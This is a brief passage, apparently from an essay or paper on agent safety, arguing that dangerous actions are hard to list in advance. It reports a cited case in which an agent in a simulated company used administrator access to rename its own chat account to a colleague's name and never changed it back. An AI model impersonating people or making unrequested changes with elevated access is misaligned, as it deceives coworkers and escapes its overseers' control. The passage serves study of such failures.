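The designer has to recognize the dangerous actions in advance, which is difficult on an open task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. A designer listing irreversible actions would probably have included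 payments and deletions, but might not have thought of renaming a user.
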